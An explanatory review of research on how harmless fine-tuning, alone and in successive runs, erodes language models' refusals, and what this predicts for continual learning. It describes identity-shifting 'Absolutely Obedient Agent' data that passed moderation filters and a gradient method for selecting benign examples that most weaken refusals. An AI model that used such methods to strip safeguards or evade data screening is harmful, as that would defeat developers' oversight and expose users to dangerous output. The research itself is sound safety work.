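# Loss of safety behaviour under repeated fine-tuning, and what it predicts for AI models that keep learning after deployment

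## Safety training, fine-tuning and the forecast about continual learning

Safety erosion is the weakening of a language model's trained safety behaviour, chiefly its refusal of harmful requests, after further training. Harmless training data can cause it, and the loss tends to grow over successive rounds of training. Some researchers think this previews a problem with continual learning, which is learning that lastingly changes a system while people are using it. They reason that if a few thousand harmless examples can weaken refusals in the laboratory, a model whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) change every day in service might gradually lose its safety training, even without an attacker. Most of the experiments behind this forecast use open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

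### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an introductory article on the news site Transformer, equates learning with updating these weights.

One such update is a gradient step. The training program feeds the model a piece of text, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A number called the loss measures the error. Usually it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: about 2.3 if that probability was 10%, about 0.7 if it was 50%. The program then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew a little.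 These slopes together make up the gradient, and each weight moves a short way against its own slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.800, the slope of the loss is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, one update changes the weight to 0.795. Training repeats this update many times. The update rule has no term for what the model could already do. A step computed from a batch of German summaries lowers the loss on German summaries, but its effect on the model's other behaviour is unmeasured unless someone adds a test for it.

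Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, uses an enormous body of text. The resulting model will continue almost any text in a plausible way, including a recipe for a nerve agent. Developers then train it again so that it behaves acceptably. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This safety training teaches the model to refuse some requests, so it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent but still explains how to treat a wasp sting. Both answers come from the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says there is "no firewall" between the weights that carry safety and the weights that carry ability.

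Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it drafts new ones in the house style. The runs can be short. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026), one round of plain fine-tuning takes 936 gradient steps on 5,000 examples.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. For each weight matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with W + BA, where BA is also scaled by a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.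 An article in Transformer compares the addition to a sticky note in a cookbook. The comparison conveys how few resources LoRA needs, but it is slightly misleading about safety. Because the model computes with the sum, a small addition can change its refusals even though W stays the same.

Sequential fine-tuning is a series of training runs, each starting from the model the previous run produced. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado train on program code, German-language summaries and science questions, in varying order, and merge each LoRA addition into the model before the next run. Researchers, including these two, often call this procedure continual learning too. But in sequential fine-tuning, unlike learning in a deployed system, somebody chooses each dataset, starts each run and can stop to test the model between runs.

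Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. A model fine-tuned on German summaries might become worse at writing Python. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it persists in large language models. A usual remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the earlier desired behaviour into the new training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a model that can forget abilities could also forget its safety training. This is a reasonable guess about the mechanism, but it needs its own evidence. A lost refusal is also harder to notice than a lost skill, because customers complain when a model stops writing good Python, but the missing refusal shows only when somebody makes a harmful request.

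### Two measures of refusal

The main measure of safety erosion is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully:

ASR = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado take their requests from HarmBench, a public test set that covers topics such as cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological weapons. They drop the copyright items, which leaves 240 requests. A second model, trained only for this task, labels each answer harmful or safe. If it labels 24 of the 240 answers harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) is 10%. "Attack" is a strong word here, since the requests ask for harmful material directly and use no tricks to get round the refusal.

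Models seldom start with an unsafe response rate of zero, so erosion means a rise above the model's own starting rate. With 240 requests and a rate near 10%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a rise of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence of erosion by itself.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that a model refuses. A typical example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which has a violent verb but an innocent meaning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use 500 requests from the OR-Bench test set and 250 from XSTest, and again a separate model does the labelling.

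For both measures, higher is worse. Either is easy to reduce to zero if the other is ignored. For example, a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, but its over-refusal rate is 100% and it is useless. An experiment that reports only the ASR can't distinguish a safer model from one that refuses more requests of every kind. Neither measure covers honesty or how an AI agent behaves in the middle of a long task, so "safety" has a fairly narrow meaning in most of these experiments.

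### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Developers of today's large models usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Later they train a new version, test it and replace the old one. The tests depend on the weights staying frozen. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains, testers examine a fixed model that is meant to be the one users get, so their findings hold until the next version arrives.

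The initiative illustrates the alternative with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and each response changes CodeBot's weights while it remains in use. After six months, the weights differ from the ones that testers evaluated. No release date separates the tested model from the changed one, and there may be no obvious time to test again.

Much of what looks like learning in current products leaves the model's weights unchanged. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and the coding agent Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. Such systems store text outside the model and add it to the model's input when it seems useful. This matters a good deal for safety, because an operator who finds a harmful note can delete it, while nobody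 has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

The weights of released models seem to change little after deployment. In late October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which proposes a new method for continual learning, described deployed models as "largely static", with a fixed knowledge cutoff. A week later, Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) named text memory (notes, wikis and files of instructions) as the main way today's agents build up knowledge. Engram is a young company that works on training models to use and retain such knowledge, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much agents rely on notes.

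New AI models now replace old ones very quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports figures from the cloud company Vercel that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. Because this is still replacement, each version can be tested before release, but testers have less time.

The other development is training on live use. The nearest thing to continual learning in a widely used product is probably Composer, the model inside the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a loop of about five hours that collects billions of tokens of users' interactions, turns the users' reactions into a reward, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. Composer is frozen between releases, so training still formally comes before deployment, but the interval between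 releases has shrunk from months to hours. Microsoft has begun to offer customers something related. Its Foundry platform lets them apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data, as part of a cycle in which each improvement becomes the next baseline (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*).

Opinions differ on how soon continual learning will arrive. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to it in 2026. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered continual learning at scale "pretty far" off by the field's standards.

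### The forecast in five premises

The argument from fine-tuning experiments to continual learning is usually made in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs five premises.

1. A small, harmless training run weakens a model's safety behaviour.
2. The losses from successive runs add up.
3. The cause lies in training weights that safety shares with other behaviour, and not in one particular training recipe.
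4. Developers will update models that learn after deployment in ways that keep this cause.
5. Countermeasures and tests will not keep pace with the updates.

Premise 1 comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023), which found that common, benign datasets can degrade safety training, though less than harmful data does. The effect of benign data matters because, if only harmful data did damage, the operator of a learning system could filter it out and largely stop worrying.

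Under premise 2, a small loss of safety from one run becomes a trend over many. If one run raises the ASR by two points and every later run does the same, ten runs raise it by twenty. But the rise might level off at five, or each new run might partly undo the effect of the one before, in which case the last dataset would matter more than the number of runs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado say that training in sequence substantially compounds the risk, and they also find that the order of the tasks matters. A forecast about thousands of updates depends heavily on which of these patterns is usual.

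The forecast depends on premise 3. The experiments use particular learning rates, datasets and model sizes, and no deployed learning system will copy them exactly. If refusals weaken because, for example, the training steps are too large, engineers can use smaller steps and the forecast fails. If refusals weaken because any useful change to shared weights tends to disturb them, other training methods that change those weights will have the same problem. The "no firewall" argument only partly supports this second explanation, because new training that can reach the weights behind refusal may not usually damage them.

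Premise 4 is about engineering and commerce. There is demand for models that keep learning, because a coding assistant with frozen weights repeats a mistake however often its user corrects it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's two founders imagine everyone having their own model that is always training. Something very close to today's fine-tuning could produce such a model. A comment under *Are we in a continual learning overhang* describes fine-tuning a model on selected pieces of its own experience, possibly as a removable LoRA adapter. If developers rely on text memory instead, the weights do not change and the premise is false for those systems.

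Premise 5 concerns whether operators can detect and repair erosion as fast as it occurs. If they could, even steady erosion would be only a routine maintenance problem. Cursor's five-hour loop shows that a company can test every new checkpoint of a fast-changing model. However, Jackson and colleagues name only one test suite, Cursor's own CursorBench, and do not say whether anyone also checks refusals. Testing can also miss gradual erosion if the baseline moves. If an operator compares each version only with its predecessor and accepts any rise in the ASR below two points, twenty rises of one point would all pass, and the twentieth version's ASR would be twenty points higher than that of the model the original testers approved. Comparing each version with the first as well would reveal the total rise, but somebody has to make that comparison and keep the old tests meaningful as the model's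 abilities grow.

If all five premises hold, a model can legitimately pass its safety tests and then become unsafe through ordinary use, even if no user attacks it and no developer is careless by present standards. The original test results would no longer describe the model in use. At a meeting in Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi made a similar point about models that keep learning, saying that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reports.

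The argument depends on all five premises. A reader who gave each one an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about a 33% chance. The premises are not really independent, since good evidence for a cause in shared weights would also make harm from a single run and from repeated runs more plausible. Still, a person can accept every experimental result in the field and reject the forecast because they expect developers to keep memory in text or to test often enough.

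One can also accept the forecast without accepting several stronger claims. A model can lose its refusals without acquiring hostile goals or hiding anything from its testers. The loss may not be permanent, because further safety training might restore what an update removed. The argument also doesn't establish how fast the losses would add up. Refusals could collapse in a week or erode so slowly that the change takes years to matter. Filters outside the model that screen requests and answers would keep working as before unless somebody retrained them too.

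A deployed model could also lose safety behaviour because its training rewards it for giving way to users. In the CodeBot story, users push back when the assistant refuses, many of them for legitimate reasons, and a system that trains on user satisfaction gradually learns to give way. The fine-tuning experiments are not evidence for this effect, because their new data has nothing to do with refusal and the damage is a side effect. Both problems could affect the same model, and a remedy for one might not fix the other.

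## Safety loss after a single harmless fine-tuning run

The evidence for premise 1, that one small and harmless training run weakens safety behaviour, begins in October 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. A team led from Princeton University fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could train only by uploading data to OpenAI. The team collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the ASR is the share of answers that scored 5.

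The team tried three kinds of training data. The openly harmful data consisted of 10 to 100 harmful instructions with answers that complied. The identity-shifting data was ten conversations with no harmful content, in which the model took the name AOA, for "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and carried out requests such as writing something funny about cats. The harmless data came from public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. In the table below, an epoch is one pass through the training data.

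| Training data | Epochs | ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | ASR of Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 1 | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

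(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model, and the team used the same instructions in the test.)

Five gradient steps on ten harmful examples cut Llama-2's refusal rate from almost 100% to 50%. That result matters most for deliberate attacks. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten identity-shifting examples, so that result is a bigger problem for protecting a learning system by filtering its data.

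The last three rows matter most for the forecast. The rises are much smaller than those from harmful data, but with 330 test requests the sampling error is only two or three percentage points, so chance in the choice of requests can't explain them. The damage from harmless training also varied around these averages, and was consistently among the worst for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

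### Later replications

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the safety loss recurs when the same fine-tuning run is repeated. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on 14,624 examples from each of two datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated every run five times with a different random seed (the number that sets the data order and other random elements of training), then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset.

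The size of the increase in unsafe requests fulfilled depended partly on the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, the small Llama model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Someone who trained a single model could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a new method.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to download pages for the plain pretrained versions. If they trained those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise may only mean that the models learned to answer questions of any kind.

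Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, avoided this ambiguity by doing the safety training themselves. They trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. Then they fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three ordinary tasks. The ASR was 66.0% after 5,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, 46.4% after 10,000 programming examples, and 6.2% after 5,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

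The same model kept very different amounts of safety after training on each of the three harmless datasets. A deployed coding assistant would presumably learn from data closer to the programming set than to the film reviews, which points to a larger loss of safety. But a university team added this model's safety training in a single round of 10,000 examples, and such training may well be easier to remove than a commercial model's, so the 66% should not be read as a typical loss.

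### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the individual examples responsible. Their better method follows from the gradient step. Suppose the program takes one step on a harmless example *z*. To a first approximation, the loss on some other example *z′* then falls by

learning rate × (gradient on *z* · gradient on *z′*)

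where the dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *z* also makes the answer in *z′* more likely. Now let *z′* be a harmful request followed by a harmful answer. A harmless example whose gradient resembles the gradient on *z′* will push the model towards that harmful answer, although nothing in its text looks suspicious.

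He and colleagues took ten harmful requests about illegal activities and computed the average gradient for the harmful answers, g_harm, and for safe answers to the same requests, g_safe. They then scored every harmless example by

score = g(*z*) · g_harm − g(*z*) · g_safe

and kept the 100 examples with the highest scores. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, since those usually reveal whether a refusal is coming, and they rescaled the gradients because the raw ones favoured short texts. The second term of the score turned out to be essential. Without it, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the 100 highest-ranked.

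The other method compares the model's internal state at the end of each harmless example with its state at the end of the harmful ones. It takes less compute and worked slightly better on Alpaca, but it was less reliable elsewhere, and on the maths problems it ranked the examples the wrong way round.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began with an ASR of 0% on 520 harmful requests. The table gives averages over five runs, each with 100 training examples.

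| 100 training examples | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, chosen by internal state | 71.0% |
| Alpaca, highest gradient scores | 66.5% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| Alpaca, random maths questions | 56.3% |
| Alpaca, random requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, lowest gradient scores | 3.8% |

The chosen harmless examples did at least as much damage as openly harmful ones. Many of their answers were lists, bullet points or calculations. He et al. tested the effect of format by rewriting the answers of 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." in front. The attack success rate after training rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the content was practically the same. They suggest that such data may shift the opening of an answer from an apology to a first step.

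The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B also damaged other models. Llama-3-8B reached 57.0% after training on them, compared with 25.9% after training on random examples, and Gemma-7B reached 49.3%, compared with 34.2%.

Numbered steps and calculations are a large part of what people want from an assistant, so filtering them out would remove much of what a system that learns from use ought to learn. But harmless examples differ so much in how far they weaken safety that an operator could in principle score them and leave out the worst. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring GSM8K maths problems left an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random ones, and maths accuracy was only about two points lower.

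### What a higher attack success rate can mean

A model that appears less safe after a harmless fine-tuning run may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is damage to its refusal behaviour in the strict sense. Or it may tell them apart as well as before but comply more readily with all requests. Or it may be about as safe as before, and the measurement is wrong.

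General compliance is a serious candidate explanation for the safety loss. He et al. removed refusals from Alpaca and Dolly before training, and Fraser et al. used versions without safety-related questions. Almost every request in data like these gets an answer, so a model could simply learn to comply with requests in general.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the original answers with the model's own before training it. Safety fell far less than with the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was even slightly safer than before. These data also consist of questions followed by answers, so the absence of refusals can't be the whole explanation for the safety loss. But a model already gives high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes its weights relatively little. The control therefore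 doesn't settle which kind of change the original answers caused.

Measurement error can make fine-tuned models look less safe than they are. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Afterwards, the models often answered harmful requests with a single letter. A reply of "B" to a question about making a weapon gives no help, yet the automatic judge, Llama Guard, marked many such replies as unsafe. The measured harmfulness of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but much of that rise is probably measurement error.

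The measured safety loss also depends on the test. After training on maths, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench requests and less safe on another set. The 71.0% from He and colleagues in the table above would have been 94.6% if they had counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The extra answers did not refuse, but GPT-3.5, the judge, did not rate them as fully harmful.

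A test to separate the three readings needs the over-refusal rate as well as the share of harmful requests refused, both before and after training. Psychologists use the same approach to find out whether a witness has a poor memory or is just too willing to say yes. The formula is

sensitivity = z(harmful requests refused) − z(harmless requests refused)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve: 0 for 50%, about 1.64 for 95% and about −1.64 for 5%. The figures in this example are invented.

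| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |
| After, if the model is more compliant | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| After, if it has lost discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

If every answer to a harmful request counts as harmful, the ASR rises from 5% to 20% in both cases. In the first, the model refuses fewer harmful and harmless requests, and it distinguishes between them as well as it did before. In the second, it refuses fewer harmful requests only. Both models are equally useful to someone who wants nerve-agent instructions, so general compliance still counts as safety erosion, but the first model has also become more helpful with harmless requests.

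Before anyone applies the formula, they have to rule out measurement error:

- Train several models from the same starting point with different seeds, and disregard a rise that is no larger than the spread between them.
- Check that the answers are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text.
- Give the judge harmless prompts as well. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of harmless fine-tuning in several languages, recommends this because a judge may start to read a model's answers differently once fine-tuning has changed their style.
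- Have people read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. *Lost in Refusal* adds that the reader should be a native speaker of the language.

The harmfulness figures published from 2023 to 2025 cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether fine-tuned models have become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or more compliant in general. Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the increases in harmfulness are often tens of points, appear with different judges and test sets, and recur across random seeds.

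### The training-settings objection

A more damaging objection accepts the measurements and blames the training. On this view, refusals weaken because researchers train badly, with steps that are too large or batches that are too small, and a competent engineer would see little or no loss. (The batch size is the number of examples behind each gradient step. A small batch gives a noisier gradient.)

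Some of the evidence for this comes from the papers that reported the damage. In the 2023 experiments on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. He et al. also found that smaller batches tended to raise the attack success rate (ASR). The maths run by Alssum et al. that produced the 66% figure used a batch size of five and the higher of the two learning rates tried in the 2023 experiments.

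Some of these runs also barely improved the model at the task it was trained on. When He and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 random maths problems, its maths accuracy rose from 18.4% to 21.0% and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 41.0%. A developer would probably not release a model with so small a gain and so large a loss of safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore chose their settings by task accuracy, as a practitioner would. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, varying LoRA's rank and the parts of the network it adapted. For each of the sixteen pairs of model and task, they kept the version that was most accurate on the task. Measured harmfulness fell in five pairs, rose by less than three points in eight, and rose by about eight points in one, the smallest model trained on yes/no questions. The remaining two were the Qwen models that answered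 in single letters.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 45.9% to 68.5% on GSM8K, while its harmfulness rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. Alssum and colleagues used the same maths dataset and the same judge, but their model ended at 66.0% harmfulness. The two experiments differed in the model, its original safety training, the test requests and the settings, so it is unclear which difference was decisive. But the Llama result shows that a model can learn school maths without a large loss of safety.

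The objection about bad settings doesn't account for all the results. The 2023 team trained Llama-2 on the harmless data with the batch size and learning rate that the official guidelines recommended, and its ASR still rose to between 12% and 19%. Fraser and colleagues used the same learning rate with a batch size of 64 and found damage in every case, though it is unclear which versions they trained. If bad settings are to blame, they must include some that are officially recommended, which ordinary developers follow.

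Choosing the most accurate version of a model doesn't guarantee safety either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first one or two epochs and recovered later, for reasons they could not explain. The most accurate version in their experiments usually came at the end, after the recovery. A system that learns from a stream of new conversations might see each of them only once, so it could never leave the less safe early phase. This is speculative, and the evidence on epochs conflicts, since Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five epochs.

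In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding ability, even when the method takes safety into account. The limits depend on factors such as how similar the safety data and the new data are. If this analysis is right, better settings can reduce the safety loss but not always remove it. The loss could still be close to zero for some tasks, and the analysis gives no reason to expect the 66% seen in the worst experiments.

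These results weaken Premise 1 but don't refute it. Harmless training can seriously damage safety under settings that people use in practice, but with well-chosen settings the typical change in these small models is a percentage point or two, and sometimes it is a decrease. A rise from 5.1% to 6.9% on 1,840 test requests is only about twice the sampling error. One such rise hardly matters, so the risk for a model that updates every day depends largely on whether further runs add to it.

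### Larger and closed models

Larger models have not reliably kept their safety behaviour so far, though the evidence is thin. After fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama-2 had an ASR of 28.8% at 13 billion parameters and 13.0% at 7 billion. The examples chosen for maximum damage raised both to about 71%. Openly harmful data also weakens safety behaviour in much larger models. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Lermen and Rogers-Smith, who trained Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on such data and reduced their refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. They also cite a team that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Neither result shows what harmless data would do to a model of that size.

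In 2023, the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe after fine-tuning on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, on the same two datasets, and it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before. OpenAI's precautions are the likely reason, since the training log showed a check against the company's usage policies before the new model became available. Outsiders can't see what else OpenAI did, so the result is weak evidence of how the weights would have changed without these precautions. It does suggest that a provider in control of the whole process can prevent the measured loss from a single run. The fine-tuned model still fulfilled a few hateful requests, and some of those answers were more abusive than any from the original model.

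Models fine-tuned for practical use show the same mixed pattern. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The effect of fine-tuning on Google's MedGemma depended on model size.

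## Whether the losses add up over successive runs

*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test premise 2, that the losses from successive runs add up. Chat models train on its eight tasks one after another. The "safety delta" is the average difference between a model's scores on safety tests after the latest task and its scores at the start. The only safety test used had 178 prompts, all about hate speech.

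*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung and colleagues, 2024) compared the two possible orders of safety training and training on an ordinary task. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's summary, safety suffered more when the task training came second. The models also forgot safety information about some groups of people more than others. Because the chain included only one ordinary task, it can't show whether a second would add to the damage. The main evidence on that question comes from two 2026 studies, which found different patterns.

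### Five domains in a row

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Each run used LoRA and made three passes through 5,000 examples, and they repeated the whole sequence with five random seeds. They were testing a defence, but the figures below come from their undefended comparison model.

| After training on | Safety score | Points lost in this run | Share of the previous score kept |
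|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 86% |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 79% |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 71% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 75% |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 76% |

Guo and colleagues describe the first three steps as "accelerating degradation". A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three.

The safety score is not an attack success rate (ASR). Higher is better, and it averages three tests:

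safety score = (refusal + truthfulness + (100 − bias)) ÷ 3

Refusal is the percentage of 200 harmful requests that the model refuses. TruthfulQA measures truthfulness by testing whether the model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ measures bias by testing for social stereotypes. Since refusal makes up a third of the score, a model that went from refusing everything to refusing nothing would lose 33.3 points. This model lost 66.5 points, so at least 33.2 of them must come from truthfulness and bias, which most of the other experiments on safety erosion don't measure.

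The starting figure is also hard to reproduce. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), reports that the same model scored 57.04% on TruthfulQA, counting answers that are both truthful and informative. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, the safety score would then be (100 + 57 + 100) ÷ 3 = 85.7, but Guo and colleagues report 91.4. They may have scored TruthfulQA more generously, for instance by accepting truthful answers that give no information.

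The final score in the chain raises a similar problem. Guo and colleagues think refusal falls no lower than about 20%. If truthfulness had dropped to 30%, a final score of 24.9 would require a bias score of about 75, which would be surprising after training on law and school science. In the same table, the model's average score on the domain tasks is 62.7 after medicine, after law and after code, although a model trained only on medicine should not do as well across all three subjects as one trained on all of them. Some of these entries are probably not separate measurements. The decline is believable because many other experiments also showed one, but the sizes of the steps are less certain than their small error bars suggest.

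### Three tasks in every order

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report the ASR by itself after every run, which makes their results easier to interpret. They took three tasks from TRACE: predicting the next line of a Python program, writing simplified German summaries of articles from a Swiss news magazine, and answering school science questions. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on these tasks in all six possible orders. Mistral started with an ASR of 52.1% and Llama with 5.8%.

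| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B, ASR after each run (%) | Llama-3-8B, ASR after each run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| Code, science, German | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| German, code, science | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| German, science, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
| Science, German, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |
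| Science, code, German | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |
| Mean | 64.3 → 70.8 → 68.7 | 23.2 → 29.7 → 33.5 |

All twelve chains ended less safe than they began. On average, the ASR rose by 16.6 points on Mistral, which answered half the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and by 27.7 points on Llama.

The row of means is the best available evidence on whether losses add up. Each task comes first in two of the orders, second in two and third in two, so differences between the runs can't be due to the choice of dataset. On Llama the first run added 17.4 points, the second 6.5 and the third 3.8. On Mistral the first run added 12.2 points and the second 6.5, and the third removed about 2. On both models the total damage was greater after three runs than after one, but each run added less than the one before, whereas the loss per run grew over Guo and colleagues' first three runs.

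### How small a change the test can detect

Some of the steps in the table are too small to interpret. Llama's ASR after a first run on science questions is a useful test case: harmful answers rose from 14 to 25 out of 240, or from 5.8% to 10.4%. If the two figures came from separate samples of requests, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.058 × 0.942 ÷ 240 + 0.104 × 0.896 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.025

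or 2.5 percentage points. The rise of 4.6 points is 1.8 times as large, slightly short of the usual threshold of about two.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because the researchers put the same 240 requests to the model both times. What matters then is how many answers changed. Suppose *b* requests newly received a harmful answer and *c* requests stopped receiving one, so that *b* − *c* = 11. The standard error of the rise becomes

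√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ 240) ÷ 240

If *c* is 0, the figure is about 1.3 points, and the rise is clearly real. If *c* is 7 and *b* is 18, the figure is 2.1 points, and the rise just passes the threshold.

Neither figure accounts for random variation between training runs. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds, the final ASR had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama. A change of less than about five points in a single step is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The total rises are much larger than this. In Llama's worst chain, the number of harmful answers rose from 14 to 125.

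### When a later run lowers the attack success rate

The ASR fell in eight of the 24 runs that came second or third. Five of those falls were smaller than three points and could be noise. The other three were 15.0, 14.2 and 8.7 points, and each came right after the model had trained on code.

Code is not a safe dataset, though. As the first task it raised Llama's ASR by almost 25 points. Rearranging the results by task makes this less puzzling. Below is the ASR straight after each task, depending on whether the task came first, second or third. (The second and third figures are averages of two chains.)

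| Latest task | Mistral-7B: first, second, third (%) | Llama-3-8B: first, second, third (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.2, 64.4, 62.5 | 30.4, 26.3, 22.1 |
| German summaries | 68.3, 72.7, 68.1 | 28.7, 26.3, 30.8 |
| Science questions | 65.4, 75.4, 75.4 | 10.4, 36.7, 47.7 |

After training on code or German summaries, each model's ASR ended up at roughly the same level however many runs had come before, so for these two tasks the latest dataset seems to matter more than the number of runs. Losses clearly accumulated for the experiment's third task, science questions, at least on Llama. Training on science questions did little harm to a fresh model but much more to one that had already been trained on something else. Premise 2 depends on this kind of accumulation.

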